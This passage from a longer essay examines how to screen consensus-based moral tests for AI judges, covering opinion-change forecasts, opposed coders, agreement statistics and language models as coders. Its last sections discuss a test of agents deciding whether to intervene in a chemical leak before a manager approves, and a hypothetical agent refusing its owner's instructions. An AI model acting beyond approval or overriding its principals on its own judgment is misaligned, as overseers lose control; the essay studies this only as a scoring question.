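The researchers then calculate an "argument advantage". For each kind of argument that counts, they take the share of respondents who ticked it for a verdict and subtract the share who ticked it for the opposite verdict. The advantage is the average of these differences and ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose 10 per cent of respondents tick a harm argument for the view that cages for hens are acceptable and 60 per cent tick one for the opposite view. For fairness arguments, the figures are 15 and 35 per cent. The differences are −0.5 and −0.2, so the view that cages are acceptable has an advantage of −0.35.

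The prediction rests on a finding from moral foundations research that liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives give similar weight to all five concerns. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a simple model of what follows. Suppose a society is evenly split over same-sex marriage, as are 1,000 liberals in it, and each of these liberals hears an argument from one person chosen at random. About 250 opponents will hear an argument for same-sex marriage, and about 250 supporters will hear an argument against it. If the argument for it appeals to fairness and persuades one in ten of those opponents, 25 people become supporters. If the argument against it appeals to purity and persuades one in 25 of those supporters, ten people become opponents, and support grows by 15.

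Among 1,000 conservatives, both arguments persuade one listener in ten, so 25 people move each way and the overall split stays the same at first. But in the next round, conservatives are slightly more likely to meet a supporter than an opponent, because some liberals have switched to support. Conservative opinion therefore moves in the same direction as liberal opinion, but more slowly.

Jansson and Strimling (2025) provide some direct evidence for this in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. They gave 375 people arguments about nine issues. Arguments from care and fairness could sway both liberals and conservatives, while the other kinds swayed conservatives. Earlier experiments produced mixed results, as noted in the 2025 study of global change.

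### How good the forecasts are

According to Souza's *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (2020), the 2019 study found that the liberal side had the argument advantage on 64 of the 74 issues, and that opinion moved towards the liberal side on 58. Differences in argument advantage explained half of the variation in how opinion changed over about 40 years.

The last figure is the most impressive. Someone who guessed that America was becoming more liberal would have got the direction right on 58 issues without counting any arguments. The measure mainly helps explain why some opinions moved much faster than others. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling contrasts gay rights, where opinion changed quickly, with euthanasia and bans on pornography, where both sides have powerful arguments and change is slower.

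Explaining past changes is easier than predicting new ones, so the team also made a forecast. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, worked with log odds, the logarithm of the share who hold an opinion divided by the share who do not. (This keeps a forecast from going above 100 per cent.) Their formula is

log odds later = log odds now + (*α* + *βA*) × time,

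where *A* is the argument advantage and the researchers estimate *α* and *β* from past trends. They found that *α* was about zero, so they expect an opinion with no advantage to stay where it is.

The researchers first checked the method on past data. Starting from opinion in 2010, it predicted the popularity of 63 opinions in 2018 with a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points. Assuming no change gave an error of 6.7 points, and extending past trends gave 5.3. However, they had collected the argument ratings years after 2010, and the shift in opinion by then may have affected which arguments people thought applied.

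The next survey, which the pandemic delayed until 2021, covered 60 of the issues on which the team had published forecasts. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of these issues, compared with 60 per cent for predictions based on past trends, and explained 13 per cent of the variation in how much opinion changed. Their typical error was about 5.4 points, hardly better than the 5.7 points from assuming no change, though the difference was statistically significant.

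Strimling and colleagues tested their forecasts in unfavourable conditions. The survey moved from interviews to an online form, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had also probably shifted opinion on race, policing and free speech. When the researchers excluded 14 issues connected with these events, the forecasts had the right direction for 76 per cent of the remaining issues and explained 39 per cent of the variation. But the researchers had not planned this exclusion, and an examiner screening cases cannot exclude issues because of events that have not happened yet. The forecasts run to 2030, and the researchers expect them to be more accurate over longer periods.

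The 2025 study tested for the same pattern with surveys on 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.63, so argument advantage explained about 40 per cent of the variation between issues. Souza also found the pattern in Brazil. These findings are good evidence for a theory of public opinion, though nearly all of the evidence comes from one group of researchers (Strimling co-supervised Souza's dissertation).

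It is less clear how well the measure would work on an agreement test. Survey questions tend to cover matters people disagree on, while an agreement test contains verdicts that at least 90 per cent accept. Such agreement can also take a long time to collapse. Support for the view that homosexual relations are wrong fell by about 0.5 log odds per decade in the international data, one of the fastest changes the researchers measured. At that rate, a verdict that 95 per cent accept would fall below 90 per cent after 15 years but keep its majority for almost 60. Nobody has tested the forecasts over such a long period.

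### What the coder no longer decides

An examiner could turn the measure into a marker by flagging any consensus on the side with the lower argument count. A coder would record which arguments people think apply, without having to judge which are sound. She would leave the moral judgments to other people, as does a coder who checks defenders' claims against the defenders' own standards.

Whom she asks also matters surprisingly little. Vartanova and her colleagues compared the ratings of different groups on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. American liberals and conservatives scored 0.93, and even groups with identical views would have scored only about 0.94 because of chance differences between samples. People on opposite sides of an issue also mostly agreed about which arguments applied to each side, though less closely in Israel and Brazil than in America and Britain. Coders A and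 B, who flagged different cases in the ten-case test, would probably flag the same ones if they used this marker, but we can't count on that with any of the others.

The marker also resembles one of Appiah's proposed signs, that defenders of a doomed practice appeal to tradition. The researchers' list counts conformity to tradition as an argument from authority. In the global data, an advantage in arguments from authority, loyalty and purity was associated with falling support (a correlation of −0.65).

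The marker might still have failed in a slaveholding town. One of the harm arguments is that someone cares for a weak or vulnerable person, and George Fitzhugh would have ticked it as an argument for slavery. One of the fairness arguments is that someone is denied his rights, and planters, thinking of their property, would have ticked it as an argument against abolition. Their neighbours might have ticked the same arguments for the other side, but few of them had heard an abolitionist speak. The count could easily have been near zero. In Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg’s Climate Activism Effective?*, Strimling says people can stretch arguments to fit their position only a little. But a study by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*, found that people often use harm arguments strategically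 in debates about women's bodies.

### Which arguments to count

Researchers also have to choose which kinds of argument to count. The 2019 study counted harm and fairness. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, published in 2023, adds violence and liberty. The global study counts harm, fairness and liberty in its main analysis, and also violence in the analysis planned beforehand. The researchers chose these kinds because surveys suggest that nearly everybody finds them relevant, which is a psychological reason rather than a moral one.

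Even so, the choice favours liberals. *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* (Strimling, Institute for Futures Studies) says that public debate itself tilts this way. A marker based on this tilt will mostly flag conservative agreements. For example, the view that abortion can be justified had an advantage of 0.20 in the 2025 ratings. An examiner using those ratings would drop an abortion case in Nigeria, where most people condemn abortion, and keep it in Sweden, where most accept it. The marker would not help J2, which dissents from a consensus that abortion is acceptable in the ten-case test.

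J2's supporters would call this biased. The examiner could answer that she is only predicting what people will think, and that a forecast can be accurate even if it always favours the same party. That answer is fair as long as she does not also claim that the flagged verdicts are likely to be wrong.

The examiner also can't assume that the forecast will work everywhere. The international surveys began in the 1980s, and they represent the Global South less well than the North. Only people from Greece and the United States rated the arguments for the global study. The pattern was also weaker in societies that rely less on arguments from harm and fairness. Strimling told Nautilus that the process cannot work unless people discuss the issues. From 1836 to 1844, the U.S. House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without debating them, so the theory might have worked poorly in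 that society, where the examiner needed it most.

### Predicting change or detecting error

Even if researchers overcome all these problems, they have to calibrate a marker for it to predict reversals well. This means comparing past agreements that people later abandoned with those that lasted to find out what distinguished them. Researchers could use every reversal they can find, or only those that corrected a mistake.

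If researchers define a marker using every reversal of moral consensus, they need no moral premise, but the marker will predict changes for the worse as well as improvements. Prohibition, which Appiah contrasts with abolition, is an example. In 1919 the United States amended its constitution to ban the trade in alcohol, with the eventual approval of 46 of the 48 states, and in 1933 it repealed the ban. Nobody polled the public about drink in 1919, so these votes are only a rough guide to moral opinion. But if opinion moved with the law, most Americans turned against the trade and then changed their minds again within 15 years.

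A marker that predicted both changes would have been accurate both times. But if selling beer was acceptable all along, the first change was for the worse, and if it was wrong all along, the second was. An examiner can therefore tell, without judging whether selling beer is wrong, that the changes cannot both have corrected a moral mistake unless something happened in between to change what was right.

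It is also hard to say what the argument count would have predicted in 1919. Campaigners for the ban made harm arguments about drunken husbands who beat their wives and spent the rent, while their opponents talked about liberty. A count of only harm and fairness arguments might well have favoured the ban and failed to predict its repeal. A count that included liberty would have been closer.

Alternatively, the researchers could calibrate the marker only on reversals that were corrections, so that it detects errors. They would then have to decide which reversals were corrections. Souza reports that 62 per cent of Americans opposed legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 2000 and 60 per cent supported it in 2015. Most supporters think the country corrected an injustice, while many conservative Christians, Muslims and Orthodox Jews think it made a mistake. The researchers cannot include this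 reversal or count it against the marker without taking a side. If they leave it out, they lose one of the best-documented reversals.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Researchers study 40 verdicts that people once agreed on, and the marker flags 20 of them. People later reversed 12 of the flagged verdicts and four of the others. Nearly everyone now regards five of the 12 reversals as corrections and one as a mistake, and people still argue about the other six. The four reversals of unflagged verdicts were all clear corrections.

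| What the researchers count | Among 20 flagged verdicts | Among 20 others |
|---|---|---|
| Every reversal | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) |
| Only agreed corrections | 5 (25%) | 4 (20%) |
| Agreed corrections and all disputed reversals | 11 (55%) | 4 (20%) |

The marker predicts change well, but its usefulness for detecting error depends on how one judges the six disputed reversals. It is very useful if all six were corrections, but barely better than picking verdicts at random if all six were mistakes.

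The researchers might avoid the dispute by relying only on changes that are widely agreed to be moral corrections, such as abolition and votes for women. They would still need a moral premise, but almost everyone would accept it. However, there are few such cases, and nobody surveyed people in 1850 about which arguments they thought applied to slavery. Asking people today would mostly show what people have since learned to think about it.

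The verdicts that never changed pose a worse problem. In the example, people kept 24 of the 40 agreements, and the calibration treats all 24 as correct. If the acceptance of cages for hens is one of them and is a mistake, the researchers will calibrate the marker to miss mistakes of that kind. They would have to assume that people are right about everything on which they have not yet changed their minds, and screening exists because that assumption is doubtful.

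### Whether an unstable consensus is a bad yardstick

The examiner could reply that she meant to detect consensus that is likely to change, not consensus that is wrong, because a consensus that is likely to change is a poor standard whichever way it changes. On this view, she drops the slavery cases because the answer key will soon be out of date. She would drop cases about drink in 1919 and again in 1932 for the same reason, without having to say which change was an improvement.

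This policy makes sense if she wants a certificate that people will still accept in 20 years. But a tape measure that will stretch next year gives correct measurements today. Likewise, a consensus can be correct now even if people are about to abandon it. The examiner needs some reason to think that a coming change casts doubt on the present verdict.

The global study contains a useful test of her policy. In surveys from 35 countries, the odds of accepting that parents may beat their children rose by about 15 per cent per decade, although that view's argument advantage of −0.28 implied a fall. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, although its argument advantage was positive. Strimling and colleagues call the result for immigrants a clear miss, and suggest that rising migration may have made people worry about things that the theory ignores.

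Suppose 92 per cent of people in a country say that parents should not beat their children, and this majority is shrinking at the rate found in the surveys. After 20 years it will be just under 90 per cent. The argument-based marker would keep the case because it wrongly predicts that the majority will grow. A marker based on the recent trend, or on a perfect forecast, would flag it, so better forecasting would make the screening worse in this case.

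If the examiner drops the case, screening protects an AI moral judge that recommends beating children, although it was meant to protect the abolitionist. It also removes the question from the test just when more parents are becoming unsure of the answer and might ask an AI judge.

A change in opinion rarely concerns only one case. If people become more willing to accept violence against children, they may also change their minds about caning in schools and about when neighbours should call the police. An accurate forecaster would flag all of these cases together. The examiner could accept losing one case in 100, which hardly affects a score, but without any of these cases the certificate would no longer cover the subject.

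She might instead argue that future people will know more than we do, so if they will reject a verdict, that is some evidence against it. That may be true on average, but it depends on why opinions change. If Strimling and colleagues are right, opinions change largely because arguments from harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone. Someone who thinks these considerations matter most will expect the changes to be improvements, while someone who thinks loyalty, authority and purity matter just as much will expect future people to neglect half of morality. Both can accept the same forecast, but a coder can treat it as evidence of error only if she agrees with the first.

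## Having opposed coders apply the markers

In many commercial arbitrations, each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. People accept that the first two may have sympathies, and expect those sympathies to differ. An examiner could likewise accept that her coders rely on moral views when they apply the markers, and make sure those views don't all come from one camp.

### Setting up the panel

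She would first write down what each marker requires. Coders would easily agree on a criterion such as "flag the case if a vulnerable group went unheard", but it would leave much of their disagreement unresolved. According to the University at Buffalo, liberals and conservatives largely agree that it is wrong to harm the vulnerable, but they disagree about who is vulnerable. It would be better for each coder to list everyone who could lose a home, an income, their freedom or their life through the practice, and then count how many of them the examiner asked. Two coders may still write different lists, but anyone can see where they differ.

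Next she recruits coders from camps that disagree, such as coder A, who thinks farm animals are affected parties, and coder B, who thinks fetuses are. Both answer the same questions about every case, and the cases include practices that each camp favours and practices that it opposes, because a one-sided set can make one camp look stricter than the other. Womick and colleagues criticise a standard questionnaire on moral values for this, since it tests respect for authority by asking about obedience to church leaders. They cite research in which liberals cared more than conservatives about obeying an authority when the authority was an environmentalist. For the same reason, a coder who says that women with unwanted pregnancies went unheard in Nigeria should also have to say whether anyone spoke for fetuses in Sweden.

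Finally, the examiner publishes each coder's flags and a figure for how well the coders agreed.

### Agreement beyond chance

When flags are rare, percent agreement makes coders look more reliable than they are. Suppose A and B each flag ten of 100 cases, with four cases in common. They agree on 88 cases, the four they both flag and the 84 that neither flags. But if each had picked ten at random, they would have agreed on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

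The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

*κ* = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that a kappa of zero means the coders agree no more often than they would by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1. If A and B had each flagged 50 cases and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.76.

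Statisticians dispute how to estimate chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that Cohen's method has been criticized and that one by Kilem Gwet has gained popularity. For the coders with ten flags each, Gwet's formula would give 0.85 instead of Cohen's 0.33. The examiner should therefore choose her statistic before she sees the flags, so that she isn't tempted to publish whichever gives the higher score.

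In the ten-case test, coder A flags cases 1 and 2, on farm animals, and coder B flags cases 9 and 10, on abortion. They agree on six of the ten cases. Two people who each flagged two cases at random would agree on 6.8 on average, so kappa is −0.25.

A high kappa can be just as worrying. In the 1840s, American Whigs and Democrats fought over banks and tariffs. A panel in a slaveholding town could have included one of each, and the two might have agreed perfectly that the slavery cases should stay in the set. Whoever picks the camps has to know which disagreements matter, and in that town the panel most needed opponents of slavery, who were the least likely to be chosen.

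### Combining the flags

The examiner still needs a rule for cases that only one coder flags. If she drops a case when either coder flags it, cases 3 to 8 remain. J1, which dissents on farm animals, and J2, which dissents on abortion, both score six out of six and pass. Their scores no longer distinguish them from each other or from a judge that accepts the whole consensus. J3, which dissents on promises, scores four out of six and still fails.

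If she drops a case only when both coders flag it, she keeps all ten. J1 and J2 each score 80 per cent and fail, as they did without screening, so the test again penalises dissent.

The two rules differ on exactly the cases where the coders disagree. In the set of 100, one rule drops 16 cases and the other drops four. The difference is the 12 cases that only one coder flagged. The ten-case test is an extreme example because A and B share no flags.

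Suppose both coders also flag cases 7 and 8, in which a shopkeeper hides a fault from a customer. Nearly all the respondents to these cases were shopkeepers. A fourth judge, J4, rejects the consensus on both.

| Drop a case when | Cases left | J1 | J2 | J3 | J4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either coder flags it | 3 to 6 | 4/4, passes | 4/4, passes | 2/4, fails | 4/4, passes |
| Both coders flag it | 1 to 6, 9 and 10 | 6/8, fails | 6/8, fails | 6/8, fails | 8/8, passes |

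J4 passes under both rules without either camp conceding anything. Requiring both flags therefore protects dissenters whose complaint about the consensus makes sense to people who disagree about much else. It does not help J1 and J2, whose scores fall from 80 to 75 per cent.

The whole panel might have flagged slavery even if it had included one of slavery's defenders. If he granted, as Fitzhugh did, that enslaved people's interests count for something, he could hardly deny that nobody had consulted them. But he would know that flagging the case would help remove it from the test, and he could keep it in by withholding his flag. If one flag is enough to remove a case, each camp can remove whatever cases it likes, which is what factions lobbying over flags would want.

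Adding camps makes both rules more extreme. If five coders each flag a tenth of the cases independently, dropping every case with at least one flag leaves about 59 out of 100. Dropping only the cases that all five flag removes about one in 100,000. A majority vote avoids both extremes, but the result then depends on who casts the deciding vote. In the original ten-case test, adding a third coder who sided with A about animals and against B about fetuses would make J1 pass and J2 fail.

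### A certificate for each view

The examiner could also report results for each coder's flags separately instead of combining the flags. She would report that J1 passes on coder A's flags and fails on coder B's, that J2 does the reverse, and that J3 fails on both. Everyone can accept the finding about J3 without settling the dispute between J1 and J2. The nearest existing work may be *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), which trained separate models on the labels that Republicans, Democrats and independents gave to comments on LGBTQ+ news.

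A developer could easily undermine this by advertising only the certificate its product had passed. The number of certificates also grows quickly, since five disputed yes-or-no questions give 32 combinations of answers. An examiner could publish only the common combinations, but people with very unusual views, such as an abolitionist in a slaveholding town, would then have no certificate to consult.

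Such a certificate is least useful to someone who has not made up her mind. If she wants an AI judge's help in deciding whether hens matter, she cannot choose between A's certificate and B's without answering that question first. Someone who already agrees with coder A can choose, but she learns nothing from J1's pass about how it judges farm animals, because A removed those cases. One could also truthfully tell a planter that a judge which approves of selling children had passed the test based on the planters' own flags.

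### How annotators' politics affects their labels

Nobody seems to have measured how opposed coders apply the fragility markers. The closest evidence comes from studies of people labeling online posts as offensive or hateful, a task that also requires a view about who is being harmed.

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Conservatives tended to find the posts that disparaged Black people less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44) than liberals did. They also tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, the associations were weaker, and the researchers did not report one between political leaning and ratings of the anti-Black posts. They deliberately left toxicity undefined to get raters' own opinions, so coders with written criteria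 might disagree less.

Newer work offers some support for this. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) gave 34 American workers written definitions and 1,000 posts about the 2024 presidential election. Ideology was only weakly related to who applied the label "hate speech" (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). This time, the more conservative workers used the label more often, possibly because the definition included damaging falsehoods about a person, and posts about an election attack politicians of every party. But only three of the workers were Republicans, so the study is weak evidence of how a balanced panel would behave.

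Pairs of its workers agreed on about 91 per cent of the hate speech labels, but the average kappa was 0.32, almost the same as in the example with ten flags each. An examiner who published only the percentage would make her panel look far more reliable than it was.

Choosing coders by party may also miss what divides them. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that in two datasets no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect by itself, and that most of the effects came from the wording of the texts. In one dataset, though, ideology and age mattered in combination. Older conservatives rated texts as less offensive than younger conservatives did, while older liberals rated them as more offensive than younger liberals did. Two older coders from opposite parties would therefore probably disagree more than two younger coders from opposite parties.

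Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, examined four datasets and found that gender and race consistently helped explain why ratings were polarised. They also note that opposite disagreements can cancel out when researchers pool them. Coders A and B, for example, each flag two cases in ten, so reporting only each camp's flagging rate would show no difference between them. This is a good reason to publish the flags case by case.

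By one estimate, it takes up to 20 annotators per item to attribute polarisation to groups reliably. With one coder from each camp, nobody can tell whether a coder's flags reflect her camp's views or just her own. Even a larger panel may leave some disagreement unexplained. In two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments split the annotators in a way that no division into groups could explain.

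Coders who belong to an affected group may also judge a case differently from outsiders, and the difference can go in either direction. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. An examiner therefore cannot correct for a missing group by assuming that outsiders always underestimate harm.

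### Language models as coders

A language model costs far less than a large panel. Wang and colleagues estimate that one worker would charge about $130 to label their 1,000 posts, whereas GPT-4o mini did it for nine cents. The six models they tried also agreed with one another much more than the workers did, and the models' average kappa for hate speech was 0.62.

But kappa between each model and the majority of the workers was only 0.28 to 0.46. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with people, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text. A panel of models could therefore show high agreement without reading the cases any better than a human panel.

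Models can also misread which side people are on. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on tweets about abortion, 67.5 per cent of which opposed it. With a neutral prompt, the models put the figure between 27.9 and 43.9 per cent and labelled many of the other opposing tweets neutral. The researchers do not claim that this happens on every political subject, and the models were not especially capable. Still, a coder that makes this error could report that a one-sided group of respondents was balanced.

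*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) adds that language models typically lean towards the liberal left, so a single model would be a poor substitute for a panel. An examiner might create a panel by telling one model to play several people. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, did something similar with six models. They had each model answer a political questionnaire in the roles of 200,000 invented people, picked 400 roles with extreme answers, and had the model play each of those roles while identifying hateful content.

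The roles hardly changed overall accuracy, but they changed how often the models labelled texts hateful. Llama-3.1-70B applied the label to 36.7 per cent of the texts in left-wing libertarian roles and 31.5 per cent in right-wing authoritarian ones. Roles with the same ideology agreed with one another more than with their opponents, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. One model can therefore imitate opposed coders to some extent. However, all of its roles depend on what it learned in training, and if that left out some group's interests, none of the roles is likely to mention them.

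A more basic problem is that the coder has to decide whose interests count, which is part of the ability the examiner wants to certify. Suppose one model codes the cases and the examiner then tests another trained on similar text. If the first leaves out an affected party, the second may well leave it out too. The case then stays in the set, and the second model gets credit for the shared mistake. Rini's regress also applies, because someone would have to certify the first model before relying on its flags.

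Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, go beyond coding and adjust models that differ too much from a consensus. They form the consensus by combining several models' scores on 42,501 moral dilemmas, giving more weight to models that their method rates as reliable. Their stated aim is "coherence over correctness", and they distinguish a plausible alternative view from systematic divergence, which they think probably comes from misunderstanding. But an abolitionist among slaveholders diverges systematically on slavery, so this method would treat her as the one to adjust.

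A model could more safely do the clerical work. It could list everyone a practice causally affects and count those who answered. The human coders would decide who matters and could add anyone the model had left out.

### Coherence without a moral standard

If a coder, human or artificial, changes a flag when the same question is asked in different words, the coder is not applying the criterion consistently, whatever the right answer is. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a test of AI agents that extends this idea and needs no expected answers for its dilemmas.

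The researchers put each agent in three invented jobs. In one, it monitors an industrial site, detects a chemical leak, and has to decide whether to intervene before a manager has approved it. They wrote every dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times. They then scored the agents on four conditions:

- **Stability:** rewording a dilemma should not change how often the agent acts.
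- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the agent may change its verdict, but it should not go back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** the agent should not act in half of a set of identical runs and hold back in the other half.
- **Pareto viability:** the agent should not reject an option that every stakeholder prefers and every relevant authority permits.

None of the nine models tested met all four conditions in all three jobs. In one model, rewording alone changed the agent's rate of acting by 99 percentage points. Models released since then may be steadier. But coders A and B could both refuse to certify an agent this erratic, just as they can both accept that J3 fails.

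Some conditions avoid moral judgment better than others. Stability requires the rewordings to preserve every morally relevant feature, which is easy to accept for changes in punctuation but harder for the kind of added detail used in MORPH-1K. Monotonicity avoids moral judgment better. The most serious leak poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and someone who thinks wildlife doesn't count can still agree that this is at least as bad as a contained leak.

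Decisiveness is more open to dispute. An agent that acts in a share *p* of the runs scores 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the levels of seriousness, so one that acts in half the runs at every level scores zero. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person or five others, and suggested tossing a coin to give each of them an equal chance. Most people disagree with him, but he had a principle, and an agent that followed it would score zero for decisiveness. Its overall score would also be zero, because the researchers multiply the four scores together and take the fourth root.

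They describe Pareto viability as their "only normative commitment" and concede that people could dispute their judgments about who is unanimous and which authority is legitimate. To measure it, they change each dilemma so that all the stakeholders and authorities favour acting in half of the trials and not acting in the other half. An agent that makes the favoured choice in a share *c* of the trials scores 2*c* − 1.

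Suppose an agent keeps the books at a slave market. In half of the trials, an owner wants to sell a child away from its mother, a buyer wants the child, and the court allows the sale. In the other half, the owner and buyer have both changed their minds and the court forbids the sale. An abolitionist agent always refuses to record the sale. It is perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive, but it makes the favoured choice in only half of the trials, so *c* is 0.5 and its Pareto score is zero, which makes its overall score zero. An agent that does whatever the owner wants can score 1.

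This calculation counts only the owner and the buyer as stakeholders. If the mother and child count too, the examiner can't say that everyone prefers the sale and has to remove those trials. The abolitionist agent then makes the favoured choice in all the remaining trials, and its overall score rises from 0 to 1.

The paper's dilemmas mostly avoid this difficulty because they involve customers, engineers and managers, whose interests everyone agrees matter. An agent that buys eggs for a supermarket would be harder to test. If the farmer, the shop and its customers all prefer smaller cages and the law permits them, coder B might mark the agent down for refusing to buy the eggs, but coder A would say that this agreement leaves out the hens.
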